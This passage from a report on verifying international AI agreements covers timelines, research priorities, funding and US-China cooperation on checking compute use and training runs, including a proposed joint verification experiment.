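| A deployable proof of concept for proving pre-training | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Verification based on special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre | A few years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proofs in commercial inference services | 5–10 years | Ansari |
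| Widespread chips with built-in metering | 5.5–8 years | Aarne and colleagues |

These estimates have different end points. A proof of concept shows that a method can work, while Aarne's figure includes the time needed to replace much of the world's stock of chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are also estimating how long their own project will take, and research teams often underestimate this.

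Experience with nuclear verification suggests that winning a rival's trust could take longer than the engineering. The Trilateral Initiative ended after six years without settling how inspectors could authenticate its measuring device. A prototype finished in 2029 could therefore still be years from use under an agreement.

Waiting is also risky. Ansari argues that controls built into chips are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced ones, and that this period may be over by the time the controls are developed. Cankaya's design avoids the wait for new chips by adding equipment to existing data centres, but engineers would first have to finish designing and testing that equipment.

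### What to build first

Research on these questions has grown quickly. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended an early workshop on verifying AI treaties. On 17 May 2026, more than 100 attended the AViD workshop, which the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a major computer security conference.

Much of the discussion at AViD concerned proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives two reasons to start there: current methods can probably do it, and developers want it themselves because it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic had already promised a prototype, which it delivered in November as FlashProve. Evidence about training, such as how much compute a run used, would come later.

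Commercial demand can pay for the early work, but a company worried about a dishonest employee needs less protection than a state worried about another state. For example, a product built for companies may trust the chip maker's keys. Similarly, Ansari's first priority is for providers to offer TEE attestation to their customers, because the technology exists and this would be the cheapest improvement, but Ansari rates it as only partial protection against a state.

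The other candidates for early investment are faster proofs, repeatable training, wider coverage, hostile testing and trusted hardware.

Faster proofs would let a state prove more of its work without loading its weights into a machine that the verifier also has to trust. At AViD, researchers from the University of Illinois described how the gap between proving a model's answer and running the model has narrowed in the past two years. Speed matters less if the verifier checks only a sample, because the proofs then require only modest computation, even for a large run.

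Repeatable (deterministic) training is a better candidate to build first, because both re-running training and proving sampled steps depend on it. The main uncertainty is whether it works on thousands of chips, which someone could test without any cryptography. A week-long test on 10,000 H100s would cost about $3.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Wider coverage means extending proofs of training to mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to start with dense models, which are simpler. That is a sensible engineering choice, but states could evade an agreement by using model types or training methods that the finished proof doesn't cover.

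The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls "the very category that required intrusive verification". If AI negotiations began before anyone could check reinforcement learning, states might also leave it out of an agreement and move their most important work there.

Hostile testing can prevent years of work on a design that will fail, such as the original proof-of-learning. It is useful at every stage, since a team can attack a tap or a power meter long before the full system exists.

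Trusted hardware has the longest lead time, so work on it has to start early if anyone is to rely on it in the 2030s. At AViD, Adam Chlipala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how cheaper formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out errors, could remove flaws from hardware and software. Other speakers discussed open designs and ways to detect tampering. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed a way to show what a data centre is doing without replacing or refitting its hardware. The method would be based on memory tests, or cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory.

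What to build first depends mainly on when states might reach an agreement. If they might do so within about three years, most of the money should go to inspections, power meters, network taps, re-running sampled inference, and teams that try to defeat these measures. Special chips cannot be widespread by then. If an agreement is more likely in the 2030s, there is time to develop better proofs and new chips. Repeatable computation and hostile testing are useful in both cases, so they are the safest early investments.

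After AViD, funders did not settle on one order for building the techniques. AViD's organisers offered small, fast research grants. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, opened an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations in the field. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) invited proposals and offered $10,000 to each winner. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. Such support suits a young field that needs people and ideas, but grants of $10,000 cannot pay for tests on thousands of chips.

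Pressure for larger public programmes is growing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

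### Research that both sides can trust

Rivals may be able to share this research more safely than most work on AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and concludes that verification may be a suitable subject. A better way to compare hashes, for instance, does not help anyone train a stronger model. But a state that helps design a detector also learns what it will miss, so joint work should produce devices that remain secure when everyone knows the design.

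Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on the question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published through the nonprofit Safe AI Forum on 24 November, proposes turning broad policy goals into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Inspections would presumably count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proofs, and network taps as infrastructure.

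Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. They do not present any arrangement as ready. They think finding one that both governments accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and people who work in the industry. Their involvement matters because academics can agree on a design, but only governments can let a rival's equipment into a data centre, and only the operators know what would disrupt its work.

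Some Chinese scholars are more confident about the technology. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. FlashProve can do this for a model's answer, but nothing can yet do it for a large training run.

Official talks are at a much earlier stage. They grew out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about intent, access and security could easily disrupt them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system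 would not require either side to open a data centre, but it could give their technical staff a reason to meet regularly.

### Who could build a tool that neither side suspects?

The United States and China would each worry about a device made by the other. One possible answer is a neutral supplier. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in Australia in September 2026, argues that countries without leading AI companies are well placed to help, because they have no such companies to favour and no advanced programme that could use stolen secrets. It proposes Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test-ban treaty and could try out power meters in some of its 160 data centres.

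The Lowy Institute concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it suggests that the ally take a role within a multilateral body. Even a neutral country would probably have to buy its chips from one of a few foreign manufacturers, and either rival's intelligence service could tamper with them on the way. Neutral countries are better suited to hosting trials and publishing the results than to supplying a device that everyone must trust.

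According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a chip that both sides trust is probably unattainable, but rivals can agree to physical inspection. This favours publishing a design and having each state build its own version, so that the states can compare results as in Cankaya's sealed room.

Proofs that run on ordinary computers reduce the problem further. Each state can check a zero-knowledge proof on its own machines with a program it wrote itself, so nobody has to supply a trusted verifier. The prover would still have to audit its own software for leaks.

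Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for building confidence in such designs. In that experiment, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. An AI version could start with a public model and public data, so that a leak would do no harm. Each state would train the model in its own data centre while the other monitored the run, then repeat the exercise with deliberate violations hidden in it. Both would learn how often the equipment missed a violation or raised a false alarm before either had to rely on it with a secret model.
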